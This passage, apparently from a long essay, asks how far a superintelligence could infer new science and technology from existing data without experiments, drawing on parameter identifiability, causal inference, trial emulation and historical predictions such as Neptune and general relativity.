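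White and colleagues then asked what would happen if the model was slightly wrong, as models of cells always are. They wrote a more detailed version with 70 parameters, which tracked each enzyme as it picked up and released its target instead of using the formula above, and used it in place of a real cell. They chose its parameters so that the formula should have been accurate to within 10 per cent for every reaction. They then fitted the 48-parameter model to the results of Apgar's five experiments in this artificial cell. A good fit to the 7,000 data points would have had squared errors adding up to about 7,000 in units of the noise, but the total never fell below 96,000. The parameters were still fairly well constrained, to within about 40 per cent. But the model could no longer make useful predictions, because its error bars covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes.

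A test with real measurements had a similar result. White and colleagues used a model of DNA repair in small-intestine cells after radiation, and it fitted 19 existing experiments reasonably well. They then ran experiments under nine new conditions, chosen from 21,870 candidates, and repeated seven of the experiments. The model could not fit all 35 results. Its error had been about three quarters as large as the measurement noise, and was now twice as large.

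The first 19 results had already given some evidence that the model lacked something, but its estimated error was uncertain enough to be compatible with zero, and the flaw became clear only with the new experiments. An ideal reasoner would have trusted the model less than a hurried biologist might. It would have considered many versions of it with more detail and predicted a wide range of outcomes for the new conditions. That range would reflect the real uncertainty, but a designer wants a narrower prediction. The designer's best hope is a device that works across the whole range, much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Sloppiness helps here, because a device that depends only on the well-determined parameter combinations is unaffected by uncertainty in the rest.

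Recent work on the problem still relies on choosing experiments. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, 2025) gives a method for calculating how to vary the conditions during an experiment so that the results determine the parameters or distinguish rival models as clearly as possible. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for modellers, recommends simplifying the model, improving the experiment, or both. It adds that building prior knowledge into the fit can help the software run but does not make the parameters more identifiable. A system without a laboratory could still simplify the model, but it would lose some of the detail.

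### How much noise hides a formula

In the problems so far, the equation was at least roughly known. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied the harder task of finding the equation itself. They generated datasets of 25 to 400 points from formulas in two variables and added random noise. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then searched for the formula that gave the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If any other formula gave a shorter description than the true one, they counted the true one as unlearnable from that dataset, since anyone who picked it would have been guessing.

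For one of the formulas they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each level of noise. The true formula always won when the noise was low. When the noise reached about 0.6, rivals began to win on some datasets, and above 2 they won on almost all of them. At still higher levels the winner was usually something trivial, such as a constant. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues estimate the highest noise at which the true formula can still beat a constant as

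$$s_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N\,\langle\delta^2\rangle}{2\Delta + (p-1)\ln N}}$$

where N is the number of data points, ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's output over the measured range, p is its number of parameters, and Δ measures how much less likely the true formula seemed than a constant before anyone looked at the data. Take a formula with three parameters, an output variance of 1 and a Δ of 5. With 100 points, the limit is a noise level of about 2.3. With 400 points, it is about 4.3. The limit grows without end as data accumulate, so no finite amount of noise hides a formula for ever.

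This limit applies only to methods that start from the same prior beliefs and have nothing but that dataset. A physicist who knows that energy is conserved, or that both sides of an equation must have the same units, will already favour some formulas over others. If such knowledge reduces Δ from 5 to 1, the limit for 100 points rises from 2.3 to about 3.0. Reading the rest of the literature can substitute for measurements in this way, though in this example quadrupling the data raises the limit much more.

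Better analysis can also increase what the same data can determine. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, searched for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. The usual approach estimates the rate of change from noisy readings, which greatly amplifies the noise. They instead solved each candidate equation and compared the solution with the raw readings. On simulated data for a growing population and for predators and their prey, this recovered the true equations at much higher noise, sometimes from only tens of data points. Applied to real growth curves of bacteria, the method found new equations that fitted significantly better than the two standard ones. The usual method had therefore caused part of the apparent limit, and a superintelligence would presumably find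 more cases like this.

Above the noise limit, a simple wrong formula often predicts new readings about as well as the true one. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) shows this with the straight line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. When the noise is high, the program chooses a formula simpler than the line, and the paper argues that this is sensible because the extra error is tiny compared with the noise. That reasoning holds only for readings in the same range as the original data. A constant that fits well for x near zero is wrong by about 400 at x = 100, and new technology often requires predictions that far outside the measured range.

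### When the data are complete but the search is hard

A different limit remains even with perfect data. Two photographs of a wheel with one red spoke, taken a minute apart, can show that the wheel has moved on by a quarter turn, but not whether it also made one full turn in between, or seventeen. For a single wheel, the possible numbers of full turns are easy to try one by one. A system with many interacting parts has many such unknown whole numbers, and together they must never produce a negative probability.

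Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, proved that finding a system's equations of motion can be extremely hard even with complete snapshots, which show how every possible starting state will have changed after a certain time. They encoded a well-known type of logic puzzle as the task of finding an equation that explains the snapshots. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast general method for finding the equations would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The result holds for both quantum and classical systems, and more data do not remove the difficulty.

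The proof concerns the hardest cases, and real systems seem to be easier, so it is weaker evidence against the optimists than it may seem. For systems with few components, Cubitt and colleagues give an algorithm that always finds the right answer, and it could handle every quantum experiment of this type done by then. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that fitting formulas to data is also NP-hard in general, yet programs like the Bayesian machine scientist do it routinely. A superintelligence might well find shortcuts for the cases that matter, but no shortcut would work for the enzyme measured only at S = 1, because the data don't contain the answer.

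### Effective theories and the laws behind technology

Fundamental physics has something similar to sloppiness. An effective theory is accurate at one scale and insensitive to the details of physics at much smaller scales. An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from the water's density and viscosity, without knowing that water contains quarks. Cliff Burgess explains in *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* that quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, restricts how much physics at very small distances can affect larger objects.

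As a rule of thumb, an undiscovered heavy particle changes processes at energy E by a fraction of about (E/M)², where M is the energy needed to create the particle. Chemical reactions involve less than about 10 electronvolts per bond, so a new particle at 10<sup>12</sup> electronvolts would change chemistry by roughly one part in 10<sup>22</sup>. Physicists expect quantum gravity to reach full strength only at around 10<sup>28</sup> electronvolts. Its effect would be about one part in 10<sup>54</sup> in chemistry and about one part in 10<sup>30</sup> in even the most powerful particle collisions.

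These numbers are discouraging for anyone hoping to infer the final theory of gravity from existing data. John Donoghue writes in *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) that experiments will probably never settle what quantum gravity ultimately is, although physicists already have a quantum version of general relativity that works at ordinary energies. A superintelligence might still find a theory so mathematically compelling that it came to believe it, as Einstein believed his, but it would have very little data to check the theory against.

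The same numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to build something out of ordinary atoms. Physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) argues that we already know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, including biology, chemistry and technology. Carroll calls these laws, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, the Core Theory. His argument relies on quantum field theory, in which colliding ordinary particles can produce any unknown particle that could push on the electrons and nuclei in ordinary matter. Physicists have carried out such collisions at more than ten billion times the energies of chemistry, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to noticeably affect a machine. Sensitive force measurements similarly rule out an unknown long-range force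 strong enough to matter.

*We have time because we shall never know* (2015) argues that scientists can never verify that their list of laws is complete. This is true, but it applies equally to any scientific claim, and Carroll claims completeness only within the range of energies that experiments have covered. Don Page points out in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is virtually no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Even if he is right, the gap would matter for brains but not for most machines.

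George Ellis and Barbara Drossel object to the idea that the lowest level of physics is enough. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), Ellis argues that the laws of particles do not determine what happens in engineering and biology until one adds facts about the larger structure, such as how a circuit is wired. Drossel goes further in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019), arguing that no purely microscopic theory can capture how the larger surroundings act on particles. Carroll can accept much of Ellis's argument, because a full description of the particles would include the circuit's wiring, but he cannot accept Drossel's claim, and most physicists would side with him.

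Even a designer who accepts Carroll's argument completely faces a huge calculation. Fully describing the quantum state of 300 two-state particles takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and judge how far to trust each one largely by comparing its results with measurements on similar molecules. If a designed molecule is unlike any that have been measured, the fundamental law still holds, but nobody has checked whether the approximation is accurate for it.

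## What can be learned about causes without experiments

Two theories can fit every observation equally well and still disagree about what will happen when somebody intervenes. Suppose biologists photograph a large number of cells and record whether a certain gene is active in each one (X = 1) and whether the cell is dividing (Y = 1). They find that

$$P(X=1)=0.5,\qquad P(Y=1|X=1)=0.8,\qquad P(Y=1|X=0)=0.2$$

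Photographs might show that 40 per cent of cells are dividing and have a particular gene switched on, 40 per cent show neither, and 10 per cent show each one alone. If the gene makes cells divide, a drug that switches it on in every cell will raise the share of dividing cells from 50 to 80 per cent. But the drug will leave the share at 50 per cent if division switches on the gene, or if a confounder (a common cause such as a growth hormone) drives both. All three theories predict the same photographs, so no number of additional photographs would help anyone choose between them.

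The drug is an intervention, meaning it sets a variable from outside instead of letting it vary by itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y=1|do(X=1)) for the probability that Y is 1 when somebody sets X to 1. For the cells, P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.8 under every theory, but P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the theory.

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what tends to occur together, such as how often people who buy toothpaste also buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, such as by doubling the price of toothpaste. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, and even a perfect experiment can fail to answer it. Suppose half the patients survive in both the treated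 and untreated groups of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that complete knowledge of one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost always leaves some question at the next level open. The proof concerns structural causal models, in which a formula determines each observed variable from other variables and hidden influences. The result holds for almost every such model, meaning that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently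 to some intervention.

The theorem assumes that causes come before their effects, so that no variable influences itself through a loop. It also counts every possible set of mechanisms as a candidate, however contrived. Under these assumptions, even an ideal reasoner could not get from one level to the next with more observations or more computing power.

But scientists can usually rule out some mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and that anyone who knows the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can calculate the effect of an intervention. For example, an astronomer can calculate how moving the Moon would change the tides, without anyone having moved it. If Carroll is right that we know the laws behind everyday matter, those laws also determine what the gene does, but nobody can do the calculation for a whole cell.

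### Assumptions that replace experiments

When the mechanisms are unknown, researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observations if they make other assumptions. Sometimes they can infer the direction of influence between variables by measuring a third. Suppose genes A and B are active independently of each other, but the activity of gene C is correlated with both. If C controlled A and B, or if A influenced B through C, then A and B would be correlated too. The influence must therefore run from A and B into C, unless there are hidden common causes. This reasoning relies on an assumption known as faithfulness, which here means that A and B don't just appear independent because two influences cancel exactly. Many directions still can't be determined this way, because a chain from A through C to B produces the same pattern of correlations as the reverse chain.

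Random noise can also reveal which of two variables is the cause. Roll a die to get X, then toss a coin and add 0 or 1 to get Y. Whatever X is, the difference between Y and X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if you try to infer X from Y, the uncertainty depends on Y. A Y of 1 must come from an X of 1, and a Y of 7 from an X of 6, while a Y of 4 could come from a 3 or a 4. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that such asymmetries identify the cause when effects are proportional to causes and the noise does not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. With normal noise, both directions fit equally well. The method also assumes that the noise is independent of the cause and that there are no hidden common causes.

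Researchers who already know which variables might influence which can draw a diagram with an arrow for each possible influence. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for turning an expression that contains "do" into one that contains only observed probabilities. If z is the only confounder, the result is

$$P(y|do(x)) = \sum_z P(y|x,z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of severe cases but only 10 per cent of mild ones. The drug raises recovery from 40 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 per cent in mild ones. Yet only 54 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 76 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives the correct figures, 70 per cent with the drug and 60 per cent without. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification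 Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, gave procedures that use a causal diagram to find a formula for the drug's effect whenever one exists. But the procedures assume the diagram is correct, and a diagram that omits a confounder leads to a wrong answer without warning. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, likewise notes that adjustment relies on researchers knowing every confounder and measuring it properly.

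A natural experiment needs a weaker assumption, but someone has to find such an experiment. During London's 1854 cholera epidemic, John Snow found streets where two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses. One drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Snow had to assume that the companies' customers did not differ in some other way that affected their risk of cholera, which was plausible for neighbours on the same street.

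Mendelian randomisation uses inheritance as a natural experiment, because chance largely decides which gene variants a child receives. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and doctors hoped that raising it would protect the heart. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues examined a gene variant that raises HDL. If HDL was protective, carriers should have had about 13 per cent fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as non-carriers. Several drugs that raised HDL also failed in large trials. The method assumes that the variant affects the heart only through HDL, and that carriers don't differ from other people in ancestry or surroundings.

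Researchers who accept none of these assumptions can often still calculate a range for the effect, the subject of *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025). In the cell example, they might assume only that switching on a gene that is already on changes nothing. The half of the cells with an active gene would stay as they are, with 40 per cent of all cells dividing and 10 per cent not. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might divide, so with the drug between 40 and 90 per cent of all cells would divide. By the same reasoning, if the gene were switched off in every cell, between 10 and 60 per cent would divide. The gene could therefore raise the share of dividing cells by as much as 80 percentage points or lower it by as much as 20.

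### Observational estimates against randomised trials

Randomised trials can check these assumptions. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, confounders cannot influence the choice. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde studied an American job training programme that had selected participants by lottery. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the losers with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the resulting estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in picking a good one.

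The men in the surveys were a poor match for the trainees. They had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while the trainees had averaged $3,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba kept only the survey members who resembled the trainees, and came close to the lottery's estimate for a subset of the men. Imbens and Xu found that modern methods give similar estimates once the groups are comparable. But when they applied the same methods to earnings from before the training began, they generally found an "effect" there too. Dehejia and Wahba's close result may therefore have been partly luck. A careful analyst with only the surveys could have discovered that something was wrong, but could not have determined the right answer.

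Hormone replacement therapy is the best-known case in medicine. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for 20 years, found about 40 per cent less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, found 29 per cent more coronary heart disease among those who received oestrogen and progestin than among those who received a placebo. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, following each woman from the time she started taking hormones. They found that heart disease was 42 per cent more common among hormone users in the first two years and 4 per cent less common over the whole period, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Better reasoning had removed most of the error without new data, but the researchers did this only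 after the trial had shown that the first answer was wrong.

Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, tested the approach in the RCT-DUPLICATE project. They imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, registered each plan in advance, and tried to match patients on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the database and trial results was 0.82, and 66 per cent of the database estimates fell within the trial's margin of error. Two of the trials had not yet reported results when the team made its estimates. For a diabetes drug, the team estimated 9 per cent fewer cardiovascular events than with its rival, and the trial found 2 per cent fewer. For a prostate cancer drug, the team estimated 35 per cent more, and the trial found 28 per cent more, though with a very wide margin of error.

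Some of the misses were serious. A three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease reduced flare-ups by 15 per cent in its trial but was associated with a 13 per cent increase in the database, perhaps because doctors gave it to sicker patients. The correlation between trial and database results was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team made this division after seeing results. An exploratory follow-up, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that one important difference in design was whether treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because the database studies answered a slightly different question, not because of hidden confounders.

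RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that looked suitable for imitation, and agreement is weaker in a broader collection. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found a correlation of 0.58 between observational and trial results across 106 comparisons, and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. The average error was about 3 per cent, because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, also found little difference on average but extreme differences in 43 per cent of comparisons. Nearly all these comparisons used records of drugs that doctors were already prescribing to large numbers of people, and no such records exist for a drug that has not yet been developed.

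### Predicting interventions nobody has tried

The public record contains much more than observations. Most papers in chemistry and laboratory biology report the results of interventions, such as mixing two compounds or deleting a gene. PubChem, a free database, alone holds more than 200 million results from tests of chemicals on proteins, cells and other targets. These results are knowledge at the second of Pearl's levels, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent anyone from using them to answer questions about interventions. It remains uncertain how well past interventions predict the results of new ones.

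In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested whether neural networks could predict the effects of boosting two genes together. They used data from an experiment that had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs. They gave seven networks the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. Every network did worse than simply adding the effects of the two single genes. About 4 per cent of the measured effects differed from that sum by more than chance could explain. No network was better at finding these exceptions than a baseline that assumed boosting a pair changes nothing.

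The networks also failed to consistently beat simple averages or a linear model at predicting the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. Five of them had already trained on measurements from millions of undisturbed cells, but this training helped only slightly. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on the same kind of intervention in a different type of cell. We would expect this if interventions provide information that observations do not, although weaknesses in the networks could also explain it.

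Other comparisons in 2025 gave similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading networks with a simple method. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a familiar stimulus. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the question as undecided because the larger networks do better on some newer measures.

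These networks are specialised programs that were not trained on scientific papers, so their failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do with the whole literature. The success of simple addition is more encouraging for the optimists. There are about 200 million possible pairs of human genes. If the effects of the two genes in most pairs roughly add up, the results of about 20,000 single-gene experiments would predict much of what those pairs do. Finding the exceptions would still require a better theory or laboratory experiments.

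### How few experiments would be enough

Biologists would need very little laboratory work to find out whether the gene causes cell division, which they could not learn from a billion photographs. If it does, each cell in which they switch the gene on provides, on average, about 0.28 bits of evidence for that. Testing 36 cells would move the odds from even to about a thousand to one.

In theory, larger systems also need few experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that log<sub>2</sub>(N) + 1 experiments are enough to determine which of N variables directly influence which. For 1,024 variables that is 11 experiments, while changing one variable at a time can take 1,023. In one method, researchers give each variable a different ten-digit binary number. In the first experiment, they set every variable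 whose first digit is 1, each by its own random draw, and observe the rest. They repeat this for each of the other digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment sets one of them while leaving the other free. In the eleventh experiment, they set nothing and observe which variables remain connected.

The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how the researchers selected their samples, but living cells are full of feedback loops. It also assumes enough data to tell without error which variables are independent, so each "experiment" may involve thousands of measurements. For 20,000 genes, the method needs only 15 experiments, but it randomises about half of the genes at once, which would almost certainly kill the cells. If each experiment can randomise at most ten genes, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives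 about 5,300 experiments. They conjecture that 2log<sub>2</sub>(N) experiments would be enough for N variables even with hidden common causes, which is 20 experiments for 1,024 variables. Prior knowledge can reduce all these numbers, and a superintelligence that had read the literature would have a lot of it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested how efficiently AI systems choose experiments. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match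 the expert's 40. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

The study also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that thinking can substitute for testing. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the uncertainty range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn separately asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the test. The models have closed about half of the gap between the error from guessing that each score will match the previous one and the lowest error that random variation allows.

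None of the 540 AI solutions the study classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. The problems also had quick and clear feedback, which is rare in science. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a test of picking the better of two AI safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, against an estimated 77 per cent for experienced researchers.

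A factor of 2.3 is far below the factor of a thousand that would let a system use ten experiments where humans would need ten thousand. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, models would be a thousand times as efficient as experts on such problems in a little over two years. But that trend is less than a year old, and for many problems there may be no plan a thousand times better than an expert's.

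## Discoveries that theory predicted before they were observed

Scientists have sometimes worked out from existing data that something must exist, years before anyone detected it. A superintelligence without a laboratory would have to do the same, precisely enough for someone to build on the result.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, the planet Uranus was up to 100 arcseconds away from where Newton's theory predicted it would be. Astronomers had about 150 years of positions, because several earlier observers had recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel discovered it in 1781. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations astronomers considered: errors in the old records, a comet hitting Uranus, a thin medium slowing it down, a massive moon, a different law of gravity so far from the Sun, or another planet.

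The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. A heavy planet far away would pull about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so he needed a distance to start from. He took it from the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no theory behind it. His letter giving the predicted position reached Johann Galle in Berlin on 23 September 1846, and Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune that night. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that it was 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, which is less than two widths of the full Moon.

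Le Verrier's predicted orbit for Neptune was badly wrong. He put the planet 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but it is 30 times as far. He also predicted twice its actual mass and an orbital period of 217 years instead of 165. These errors largely cancelled during the decades he had data for, so his orbit was accurate enough to aim a telescope in 1846. A century later, it would have put Neptune billions of kilometres from its true position.

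Le Verrier then applied the same method to the extra drift in Mercury's orbit. He predicted another planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, closer to the Sun. In 1859 an amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, and the press named it Vulcan, but astronomers never confirmed the sighting. This time the error was in Newton's law. Le Verrier had used the same law and the same kind of data in both cases, and nothing in the unexplained motions showed whether to add a planet or change the law.

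### Gaps in a pattern

In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three unknown elements in detail from gaps in his periodic table, mostly by interpolating from neighbouring elements. One gap lay between silicon and tin, whose atomic weights (28 and 118) average 73. The elements on either side of the gap had weights of about 68 and 75, which average 71.5. Mendeleev predicted 72, and germanium, discovered in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6. He also predicted a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre, and the actual value is 5.3. Chemists had already found the other two elements, gallium and scandium, in 1875 and 1879.

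These predictions were precise enough to help a chemist recognise the elements and work with them. However, the method works only for properties that change smoothly from one element to the next, so it gave no indication that germanium would make a good transistor.

Mendeleev gave much less explanation for other predictions. Stewart (2018) reports in *Mendeleev's predictions* that the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri counts eight successes and seven failures in all. Five of the failures fell where the lanthanides, a group of very similar metals, interrupt the pattern of the table. Stewart regards these five as a single mistake. The other two were supposed elements lighter than hydrogen, including the ether that physicists then thought filled space.

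Particle physicists later used a similar method. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann noticed that nine known particles fitted a pattern with room for a tenth, and that their masses rose in nearly equal steps. Experimenters found the tenth, the omega-minus, in 1964, and its mass was within about 1 per cent of what he expected.

### Consequences of an equation

James Clerk Maxwell combined the known laws of electricity and magnetism in the early 1860s and added a term of his own. The resulting equations allow waves to travel through empty space at a speed of

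$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0\varepsilon_0}}$$

where the two constants describe the strength of magnetic and electric forces. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured an equivalent quantity using electric charges and currents. From their result Maxwell calculated a speed of 310,740 kilometres per second, and the optical measurement he compared it with was about 315,000, as *A Review on the Properties and Nature of Light* (2026) recounts. He concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. His equations also allowed waves of other lengths, and Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s, more than 20 years later. Engineers could build on this prediction, because the same equations describe how a current in a wire produces the waves and how metal reflects them.

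Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. It correctly gave the electron's magnetism, but half of its solutions described electrons with negative energy. Dirac first ignored these solutions, then proposed that electrons fill nearly all the negative-energy states. An empty state, or hole, would behave like a positively charged particle. He thought these holes were protons, but Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac accepted that the hole would be a new particle, now called the positron.

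Carl Anderson found the positron in cosmic rays in 1932, a year after Dirac predicted it. Dirac had its mass and charge exactly right, but his prediction played no part in the discovery, and Anderson apparently did not know of the theory. Few physicists connected the discovery to Dirac's theory at first, and *Diagnosing Disagreements* (Cretu, 2019) describes how Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli resisted doing so well into 1933. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* remarks that there was "not a shred of evidence" that called for antiparticles. This is true of direct evidence, but the physics behind Dirac's equation drew on decades of measurements of atomic spectra. Getting from the equation to the correct prediction took three years of reasoning, which a superintelligence could presumably do much faster.

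The Higgs boson took far longer to find because the theory did not predict its mass. In 1964 several physicists showed how a field filling all of space could give mass to particles that carry forces, and Peter Higgs pointed out that the field should have a particle of its own. That particle's mass depends on how strongly the field interacts with itself, which nobody knew. In a 1975 paper, John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos apologised to experimenters for having no idea what the mass was. *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson* (Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos, 2015) describes early studies that ruled out masses up to about 18 million electronvolts, while theorists expected the theory to run into problems at around a trillion. The highest remaining value was more than 50,000 times the lowest. Precise measurements of other particles eventually narrowed the range to about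 70 to 130 billion electronvolts, and in 2012 the Large Hadron Collider found the boson at 125 billion. More thought in 1975 could not have replaced those measurements, because the theory allowed any mass in the range.

Two other predictions included a number that experimenters could test immediately. In 1953 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that stars could not have made as much carbon as exists unless the carbon nucleus had an excited state at about 7.7 million electronvolts. Physicists in California found it within months. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shou-Cheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride thicker than about 6.3 nanometres would become a topological insulator, which conducts electricity along its edges but not through its interior. A group in Würzburg confirmed this the next year. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to designing a technology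 on paper. But the calculation relied on measured properties of mercury telluride, and the Würzburg group already knew how to grow the layers.

### Einstein's route to general relativity

Einstein had some very precise old experiments to work from, but no new one to explain. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton had found with pendulums that the two are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed their equality to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence. In 1907 Einstein realised that the two masses must be equal if gravity and acceleration are equivalent. His 1905 theory of special relativity added a second constraint by ruling out Newton's instantaneous gravity. The third clue was Mercury's extra drift, which astronomers then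 put at 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5.

The first two clues were also consistent with a rival to general relativity. Einstein and Adriaan Fokker developed this rival theory from work by Gunnar Nordström. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would drift about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction and that the Sun would not bend starlight.

Einstein also lacked the mathematics. In August 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann found that Bernhard Riemann and others had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) shows that Einstein's notebook from that period contains the correct equation for weak gravity, but he rejected it because he wrongly believed that weak, unchanging gravity must leave space flat. He later convinced himself, with another faulty argument,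 that no theory of the kind he wanted could work. Straumann estimates that these mistakes delayed him by almost three years.

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory that did not use the geometrical equations Einstein had considered earlier. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it would explain only 18 of Mercury's 43 missing arcseconds per century. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021) consider this perfectly rational in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. In November 1915 he returned to the geometrical equations and found that they explained all 43.

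If the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds is a standard deviation, Mercury's orbit favours the final theory's 43 arcseconds over the draft theory's 18 by about two million to one, or 21 bits. But that assumes the theory has to explain the whole drift. Einstein and Besso looked for another cause of the remaining 25 arcseconds or so and found none. Someone who still believed in unseen matter near the Sun could have attributed the rest to it and kept the draft theory.

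Einstein could have finished general relativity in 1912 if he had made no mistakes, because he needed no measurement made after that date. His case is therefore much better evidence than the falling apple for the view that a superintelligence could infer a lot of new science from existing data. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by induction, and that large language models are structurally incapable of the leap he made. Einstein did have few anomalies to work from, but he also had a null result accurate to one part in a billion, which was strong evidence because it ruled out a great many theories.

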